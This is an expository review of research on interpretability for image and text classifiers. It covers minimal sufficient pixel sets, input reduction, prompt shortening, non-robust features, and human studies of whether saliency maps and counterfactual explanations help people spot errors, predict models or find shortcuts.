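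Carter and colleagues reply that the choice of algorithm does not matter, because they checked every set with the network and both algorithms produced sets that people cannot interpret. This is a good defence of the claim that such sets are sufficient, but it doesn't justify using their location to infer where the evidence the network uses lies in a whole photograph.

Overconfidence does not seem to be the full explanation either. After the researchers adjusted ResNet18 so that its confidence better matched its accuracy, its sufficient sets grew only from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image. An adversarially trained network and a vision transformer also had sufficient sets that looked meaningless.

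### Do mistakes need more pixels or fewer?

If small, scattered sets are a sign of poor reasoning, they should be more common when a network is wrong. Carter and colleagues found that misclassified CIFAR-10 photographs had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones at every confidence threshold they tried. They suggest that overinterpretation may be causing some of the errors.

Kelly and colleagues found the opposite. They compared 15 ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 photographs using ReX, which ranks pixels by how much they contribute to small sufficient groups. They had correct labels for 500 of the photographs. All 15 classifiers needed more of the image, on average, when they were wrong. After adjusting for differences between the models, the increase was 2.6 percentage points, from a typical set of about 12% of the image.

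There are at least three possible reasons for the disagreement:

- **Threshold.** At each threshold, Carter and colleagues included only photographs that the network had originally classified with at least that much confidence. At a high threshold, their errors were therefore confident errors. Kelly and colleagues included hesitant errors too, and required only that the same class stay in first place. When two classes are nearly tied, hiding a small part of the photograph can change which one leads, so the search has to keep more of it.
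- **Data.** CIFAR-10 has ten classes that are easy to tell apart. ImageNet has a thousand, and some of its labels are debatable. One photograph carries the label "home theater", and two of the models called it "television", which counts as an error but is hardly a failure of vision.
- **Algorithm.** Backward selection can keep any scattered pixels, while ReX starts from large rectangles.

The algorithm can make a large difference. Both teams studied an Inception v3 model. The gradient-based search needed 9% of the image to keep 90% confidence, while ReX needed 24% just to keep the label. The stricter requirement should have produced the larger set, so something else must explain the difference, such as the search or the choice of photographs. Neither team varied the threshold, data and algorithm separately, so the cause remains unknown.

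Average set sizes also varied between models, from 5% of the image for one version of ConvNeXt to 25% for Inception-ResNet V2. The ConvNeXt classifiers and EVA, a family of large vision transformers, had the smallest sets and were also among the most accurate. EVA Giant needed 5% of the image and was right 89% of the time, while Inception v3 was right 80% of the time. Kelly and colleagues call the large models "myopic" and suggest that they may be overfitting, meaning that they have learned accidental details of their training data. But they also note that set size seems to measure how well a model copes with masked images, in which case a small set could be a sign of strength.

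Carter and colleagues treat larger sets as a sign of less overinterpretation, because people classify larger sets more accurately. In their experiments, the sets grew when they averaged the outputs of several networks, which also improved accuracy, and when they hid a random 20% of the pixels during both training and testing. For ResNet18, hiding pixels lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by one point, to 94.2%, but raised it from 75.1% to 80.4% on photographs with blur, noise and other damage. They draw no conclusions from differences in set size between separate models, whose confidence scores may not be comparable.

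Different models also select different parts of the same photograph. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap on a scale where 0 means no shared pixels and 1 means identical sets. Between the best models of each family, it averaged between 0.14 and 0.30. The scores are low partly because the sets differ in size. EVA Giant's sets typically cover 5.4% of the image and Inception v4's cover 23%, so even if the smaller set lay entirely inside the larger one, the score would be only 0.38. But size cannot explain every case. In one photograph of a seashell, ResNet152 used a region entirely separate from those of the other models.

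### Questions of one or two words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, found similar behaviour in text. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly removes the word that matters least according to the gradient, as long as the model's prediction stays the same. To find shorter inputs, they tried removing each of several of the least important words at each step. They tested the method on answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about a picture, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

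One paragraph described how Nikola Tesla spent money from John Jacob Astor. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%. Reduced inputs averaged 2.3 words for both kinds of question and 1.5 words for the sentences.

Feng and colleagues then gave crowd workers examples that the models had answered correctly. The workers did the tasks with either the original or the reduced text. Other workers chose between the reduced text and a version that kept the same number of words at random.

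| Task | People's score, original text | People's score, reduced text | Preferred reduced text to random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7% |
| Questions about a picture | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6% |
| Sentences: follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3% |
| Sentences: contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9% |
| Sentences: neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6% |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except on the paragraph task, where they measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. People did much worse with the reduced text on most tasks and hardly preferred it to random words. But their score barely fell when one sentence neither implied nor contradicted the other, and it stayed well above the one in three expected from guessing when the sentences contradicted each other. The paper's claim that reduced examples lack the information to support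 any label is therefore too strong.

The method also shortened only part of each input, so the model still had the whole paragraph, the whole picture or the other sentence. If the model gives the same answer when the question is cut to "did", it may be picking the most likely answer from the paragraph almost regardless of the question. That would reveal something about how the model behaves, but it would not make "did" the reason for the answer.

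In another example, a paragraph said where two American football teams had practised, and the question asked about the Broncos. Input reduction removed "Broncos" first. Readers could no longer tell which team the question was about, but the model gave the same answer with about the same confidence. This is stronger evidence of a fault than an unchanged answer to a nearly empty question, because only one word had been removed.

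The reduced sentences also worked on another model far more often than the selected pixels did. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 of them to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. The two models had probably learned some of the same patterns from the data. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model can learn to predict the relation in this collection from the second sentence alone, because of how people wrote the examples.

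They attribute most of the problem to overconfidence, since ordinary training never teaches a model to be unsure about nonsense. So they trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced inputs. Accuracy on normal text hardly changed, but reduced questions about paragraphs grew from an average of 2.3 words to 5.0, and people's score on them rose from 31.7 to 51.6. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on?" Training on randomly shortened inputs did not have this effect. As with adversarial training, the clearer explanations describe the retrained model rather than the original.

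### Shortening prompts for large language models

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour's *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) is the closest recent equivalent for large language models. They used delta debugging to shorten the worked examples in a prompt, which showed a model how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. They counted a removal as successful only if the model still produced the expected formulas for two test requests, and did so again when they repeated the test.

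An average of 65% of the text could be removed across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each run at two randomness settings. The share ranged from 38% for a Mistral model to 87% for the larger of two Llama models. The models generally needed the labels, numbered conditions and formulas, but not most of the ordinary prose. A person could see from the remaining text how it defines the format of the answer.

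This result differs from the one-word questions of 2018, but it doesn't show that newer models have overcome the problem. The task rewards copying a format, so the prompt must preserve that format. The study also reduced only one set of examples, which was 1,749 characters long, and none of its four research questions concerns how well people understand the result. A closer replication would shorten ordinary questions and show people what is left, as Feng and colleagues did.

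Some other recent methods shorten text without looking for a minimal set of the original words. *Prompt Minimization* (2026) describes asking a language model to rewrite a prompt as briefly as possible, which may introduce new words. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) uses a fixed rule to remove words by part of speech, with four levels of filtering.

In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) replace the human test with a second language model, which acts as a judge. They score the words in a prompt, give the judge the top-scoring half and check whether it can produce the original answer. This test is easy to run and shows whether the words are enough for another model. But the 81.3% agreement in 2018 shows that two models can agree about text that confuses people, so the judge's success is weak evidence that a person would understand the words.

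### Patterns that people cannot see

People may be unable to see the evidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many adversarial examples work by altering patterns that do help predict the class. They use "feature" for any quantity a model could compute from an input, such as how furry an image looks. A non-robust feature predicts the class in ordinary data, but a tiny change to the input can make it point away from the correct class.

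Their main experiment trained networks on photographs with apparently wrong labels:

1. Take a photograph, such as one of a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Alter the photograph very slightly so that a standard classifier calls it a cat. To a person, it still shows a dog.
3. Label it "cat" and add it to a new training set.
4. Train a new network on this set, then test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

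When the new classes were random, the visible objects were almost uninformative about the labels. The network still classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a harder version, each original class always received the same wrong label, so every dog might be labeled a cat. A network that learned from the visible objects would then get ordinary photographs wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7%, far above the 10% expected from guessing. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class.

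This matters for smallest-change maps because a similar search produces the alterations. The scattered dots in a map may mark evidence that is predictive on new photographs but that people cannot recognise. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim to medical images.

Not every adversarial example fits this account. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that could not be used to train a new network to classify ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from examples that use non-robust features. The smallest change to an input could be of either kind, and a reader cannot tell which from the map alone.

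Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful the patterns are. They built one set of images from the features of a standard network and another from those of an adversarially trained one. They then trained networks on each set with four methods, one that used labels and three that did not, such as learning to fill in missing parts of an image. They measured how accurate a simple classifier was when it used what each network had learned, as a share of its accuracy with a network trained on ordinary images.

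On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79% of the usual accuracy under all four training methods. The non-robust features kept as little as 31%, and they worked well only when training used labels. Li and colleagues conclude that the non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

The result limits what we can infer from the patterns about the world, but not about the classifier. Most of the classifiers in this debate learned from labels, the setting in which non-robust features help. A map that marks these features can therefore be faithful even if a network trained in another way would ignore them.

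Such evidence can also mislead a network. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered photographs on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to non-robust features.

The sufficient sets from CIFAR-10 are a different kind of evidence. Carter and colleagues stress that, unlike adversarial examples, their subsets contain only unaltered pixels, but hiding the other 95% is a very large change to the photograph. The result is a new pattern of dots on a plain background, selected for its effect on one network. Zhang and McMillan's black image showed that masking alone could produce almost any answer. The selected pixels also transfer poorly between trained networks, which suggests that some of their effect comes from this kind of pattern.

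### Whether to filter out the scatter

Researchers disagree about how to treat patterns like these. Fong and Vedaldi used coarse, smooth masks to suppress artefacts such as the swirls on the cup, which did not represent how the network normally works. Carter and colleagues do not want to bias explanations towards what people expect. They argue that if a model relies on meaningless-looking pixels, a faithful explanation should show them, and that a neater one may persuade users that the model works as intended.

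Fong and Vedaldi are right that a pattern's effect on the network's output in a heavily masked photograph does not show that the network used that pattern in the original. There is also good reason for caution because subsets changed with the search program and other networks could not recognise them. The exact positions of 51 pixels could mislead someone who wants to predict how a network will handle ordinary photographs.

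Carter and colleagues are right that when a filter imposes a property on explanations, finding that property in them is not evidence that the model relies on it. The experiments with random pixels and mislabelled photographs show that networks can learn from patterns people cannot see. Ilyas and colleagues argue more generally that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, its explanations cannot be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people.

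Distinguishing filters that restrict a region's shape from those that favour a position resolves part of the dispute. Fong and Vedaldi restrict the shape of a region but not its position, so a smooth mask could still reveal that a network recognises pizzas by the plate or pandas by the bamboo. A filter that pushes the map towards the object would hide both. Carter and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which were in the photographs because dermatologists had already suspected cancer. A smooth mask could reveal this fault, but a method that confined its map to the skin lesion would hide it.

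## What do people learn from these maps?

A reader can learn nothing from a map even when it describes the model correctly. Readers may want to spot the model's errors, predict its answer to a new input, find a shortcut it relies on, or learn what to change to get a different result. A map that helps with one of these tasks may not help with the others, so each needs its own test. Such tests are fairly rare. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites a review of 100 studies of counterfactual explanations, which found that only about 21% of them involved human evaluation.

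### Spotting the model's errors

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people without specialist training to judge whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a map, and one kind of map was an extremal perturbation, a smooth mask of the region that best preserves the label's score. Another group saw the three training photographs from the predicted class that most resembled the input.

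Each person judged 30 photographs, either from all of ImageNet or from its 120 dog breeds. The classifier classified one third of the photographs correctly and another third incorrectly, and the rest were adversarial examples. The table gives people's average accuracy.

| Extra help | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal-perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
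| Map of the most noticeable object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, similar photographs gave the best result, 2.2 points above extremal perturbations. The paper reports a statistically significant advantage for similar photographs only over the other two kinds of map. On dogs, people did significantly worse with either extremal perturbations or similar photographs than with the confidence score alone. About two thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than any group that judged dogs.

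Errors are much rarer in normal use, so Nguyen and colleagues also weighted the results for unaltered photographs by how often each kind occurs. On ImageNet, people with only the confidence score then scored 84.8%, and those who also had a map scored up to 88.8%. But the map made without the classifier helped too, so much of the gain may have come from drawing attention to the object. On dogs, a simple rule that accepted any label above a fixed confidence scored 81.1%. People with maps did worse than this rule, while people shown similar photographs scored 82.9%.

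An extremal perturbation marks the part of an image that best supports the predicted label, whether or not the label is right. In one example, the classifier labelled a bee eater "lorikeet". A map of that photograph can mark the bird, but someone who doesn't know what a lorikeet looks like can't tell from the map that the label is wrong. Photographs of real lorikeets show a blue and orange pattern that the bee eater lacks.

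Localisation scores did not predict which maps would help. For extremal perturbations, the correlation between these scores and people's accuracy was close to zero on both sets of photographs.

People may also overestimate how often a classifier is right. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), saliency maps helped participants predict a classifier's results, but participants still expected it to be right in 67.3% of cases, when it was right in only 42.9%.

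### Predicting the model's answer

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people and asked them to learn how classifiers separated pairs of classes. Over three rounds, participants studied 15 photographs with the classifier's answers, and some also saw maps. After each round, they predicted the classifier's answers for seven new photographs without maps. Hiding the maps during the test prevented participants from reading the answers off them.

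The table gives accuracy after the last round for two of the six methods tested.

| Classes | No map | Gradient map | Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9% | 73.3% | 84.1% |
| Two plant families, from their leaves | 78.6% | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8% | 58.2% | 54.1% |

Over all three rounds, gradient maps gave a statistically significant benefit only for leaves, and Grad-CAM only for huskies and wolves. No method helped with the foxes. None of the six methods searches for a smallest change, but the gradient map is closely related to the smallest L2 change.

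Colin and colleagues suggest that maps show where to look but not what to look for. If a map marks the ears of both kinds of fox, the reader still doesn't know whether the classifier uses their shape, size or colour. In support of this, they found that maps helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. A better deletion score did not make a map more useful to people.

Maps can even make people's predictions worse. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, told online workers that a classifier had mislabelled a photograph and asked them to pick its wrong answer from five options. Some workers saw extremal perturbations of three sizes, a Grad-CAM map and a SmoothGrad map together. In the better controlled of two experiments, which used separate groups of workers for the same 200 photographs, workers' accuracy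 was 73% without the maps and 63% with them.

Accuracy fell most, from 84% to 66%, when the classifier had confused two similar-looking things. The other four options were random ImageNet labels, so workers could often find the answer by choosing whatever looked most like the object. The maps may have distracted them from doing this. Because everyone in the map group saw all five maps, the experiment can't show whether extremal perturbations were harmful by themselves.

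Sufficient sets have done better when people see several of them. Shitole and colleagues drew a graph that starts from three sufficient sets and shows how the classifier's confidence falls as patches are removed one at a time. They showed 60 students pairs of partly hidden photographs and asked which photograph in each pair the classifier would label more confidently. Students with the graph averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10. Those with a single map averaged 5.3 with Grad-CAM and 5.4 with I-GOS, a method that searches for a mask. Guessing would average 5.

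The students with the graph were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while those with a single map were about equally confident either way. In a follow-up with 40 more students, scores were significantly lower with the three sets alone than with the full graph, so a large part of the benefit came from seeing the effect of removing each patch.

This test was easier than predicting answers to new photographs. Every question was about the photograph in the graph, which showed the classifier's confidence for other partly hidden versions of it. Students could also click on an option to highlight the relevant parts of the graph. The result shows that people can use the graph to reason about one photograph, but it doesn't show that they learned a rule that applies to others.

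A recent study of tabular data did test people on new inputs. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 236 people to four groups and showed them all a model's house-price estimates. One group got no explanation, and the others got importance scores, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual that gave a range of values for each feature. When participants later had to predict the model's estimates for new houses without help, no group did significantly better than the others.

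While the model's estimate and the explanation were still visible, people shown ranges guessed the true price more accurately than people shown no explanation. The improvement from single counterfactuals was not statistically significant. The paper found no significant difference between the three types of explanation, though it says its results clearly show that ranges are superior.

### Finding a shortcut

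The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, not on the animal. The improvement with Grad-CAM suggests that maps can reveal a shortcut when it lies outside the object in the photograph. If the shortcut is the object's colour, a map that marks the object does not reveal it.

For *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) created pictures of two imaginary animals that differ in leg position. They also made colour and block shape vary with the type of animal, then trained a network on the pictures. Because they could change one property at a time, they could measure how much the network relied on each. Participants judged whether each of five properties was relevant to the network.

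One group saw counterfactual pictures. To make them, the researchers changed the network's internal values in the direction that most directly altered its answer, then converted the result back into a picture. Another group saw a plain grid of pictures sorted by the network's answers. Of the 240 people who completed the study, 192 gave usable responses.

| Property | Counterfactuals: correct | Plain grid: correct |
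|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 100% | 85.9% |
| Colour (relevant) | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| Average | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The difference between the averages was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals helped people find the colour shortcut, but they also changed the background slightly, and 12 of the 21 people who mentioned noticing this took it as evidence that the background mattered. A smallest-change map carries a similar risk, because it can include many tiny changes and the reader has to decide which ones to ignore.

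People can also make the opposite mistake and think a network relies on a shortcut that it hardly uses. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested networks trained on photographs that contained captions. The networks relied much more on the picture than on the caption. Fifty people looked at saliency maps and judged which of the two mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, and they reported high confidence about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

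### Knowing what to change

Counterfactuals seem best suited to this purpose, since they state a change that works. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) tested them in an online game in which players learn by trial and error which plants to feed to aliens. Players who received counterfactuals did better than those who received no explanation.

A follow-up, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), compared the closest counterfactuals with counterfactuals restricted to plausible inputs. Players shown the closest ones did better, which is direct evidence in favour of small changes, but they were no better at saying which plants mattered. People can therefore learn to get the result they want without being able to describe what the model depends on.

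In the game, players can try any combination of plants and see what happens. A loan applicant can't experiment so freely, and the smallest change by a mathematical measure may take the most effort in practice. One person may find it harder to get a £2,000 pay rise than to pay off a loan, while another may find the opposite. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) studied how 41 people judged counterfactuals for realistic credit applications over two days. It argues for measures of difficulty that adapt to each person.

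### Trust without a task

A convincing map can increase trust without improving anyone's decisions. Adversarial training can make gradient maps less stable, and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* tests whether blurring a network's internal feature maps restores that stability. Blurring restored about two thirds of the lost stability on pictures of clothing, but almost none on CIFAR-10.

In the human test, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision saw gradient maps from three networks without knowing which network produced each map. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with two statements: that the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and that they trusted the classification because of the map. At the end, they chose the map that was easiest to understand. The last column of the table, which the students did not see, gives each network's accuracy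 on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Training | Enough information | Trust | Easiest to understand | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% | 80.8% |

The students trusted the most accurate network least. Their trust would make more sense if they expected attacks, because the other two networks resisted attacks far better. But the students had no task with right and wrong answers, so the study shows only which maps they liked and trusted. It also tested gradient maps rather than smallest changes, and according to the paper, the effect on other kinds of explanation is unclear.

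The house-price study measured trust by how often participants let the model decide. When they could see all ten features of a house, those who had seen ranges did so more often than those given no explanation. This was usually sensible, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, but it doesn't show that they had learned when to overrule the model. When the researchers hid three of the features, the explanations made no significant difference to how often people relied on the model.

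*MorphoSHAP* (2026) describes a survey in which 43 people tried to name an object after seeing only the region a map had kept. Naming it correctly would show that the region is recognisable, but people could do so without learning anything about the classifier.

### Counterfactuals for medical images

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* applies smallest changes to brain scans and photographs of skin lesions. The aim is to show what would have made a classifier report disease in an image that it had called healthy. The method works as follows:

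1. Find the most similar image that the classifier calls diseased.
2. Use ReX to find a set of pixels that explains that answer, and record their values.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy-looking image and gradually shift the pixels inside it towards the recorded values.
4. Stop when the classifier's answer changes. If it doesn't change, try a larger rectangle.

This avoids using a second neural network to create the altered image. Such a network would make it hard to tell whether a change reflects the classifier or the image generator. The change the search finds is only approximately the smallest, because it depends on which diseased image the search starts from and where it puts the rectangle.

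The researchers tested 560 brain scans and 277 skin photographs. With complete explanations, which are both sufficient and necessary, the method changed the classifier's answer for 85% of the scans and 67% of the skin photographs. Each altered image had to stay within a set visual distance of the original. On one of the two distance measures, the limit for skin photographs was almost twice as loose as the limit for brain scans.

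No clinicians took part in the study, so the success rates measure how well the search changes the classifier's answer, not whether the images help doctors. The paper leaves that question to future work. In a useful next test, clinicians would try to find scans where the classifier had missed a tumour, with and without the altered images.

The paper also warns that the altered images do not simulate disease. A small change with no medical meaning may be enough to make the classifier label an image as tumour, and the method is meant to expose such faults. A doctor would therefore be wrong to read an altered patch as a picture of an early tumour.

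### Four common misreadings

A feature that a map leaves unmarked may still matter. If a map of a cat marks only an ear, the tail may be enough for the same answer. A reader needs to see other minimal sets and what happens to the answer when the marked region is hidden. In *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), students' average accuracy rose from 57% to 86% after they saw the paper's graph of sufficient sets, but fell slightly with single maps. The paper suggests that single maps may have misled students into focusing on one explanation.

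When a map puts dots on a fox's ear, the classifier may be responding to the colour of the fur or to a fine texture, even though the dots seem to mean "ear". In Carter and colleagues' experiment, people rarely recognised a photograph from the few pixels that were enough for the networks to classify it. To find out which property matters, a reader needs to see the model's answers to versions of the picture that change one property at a time, such as the ear's colour but not its shape.

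A map may look tidy because its method allows only smooth patches. A smooth patch over a skin lesion can suggest good medical judgement even if the classifier relies partly on a ruler elsewhere in the photograph. The map should come with a description of the shapes its method can produce. It should also come with the classifier's accuracy on lesions photographed without rulers, which no map of a single photograph can show.

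**"A change that flips the model would change the real-world outcome."** In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked people to advise a friend called Tom, who wanted a higher salary. An AI system had predicted that he earned less than £30,000. Some participants also read invented counterfactuals, for example, that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

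In a first experiment with 93 people, those who read the counterfactuals recommended such changes more strongly than those who saw only the prediction. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought the factors predicted salary, so the counterfactuals had affected people's beliefs about causes. The effect was fairly small, but it appeared again in a second experiment with 271 people. Some of them read the counterfactuals along with a short note explaining that the system learns correlations and that its explanations don't identify causes. Their recommendations were no stronger than those of people who had seen no counterfactuals.

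The note corrects the misreading, but it doesn't show what would raise Tom's salary. To find that out, he needs evidence about what affects pay, such as a study of people before and after they gained a qualification.
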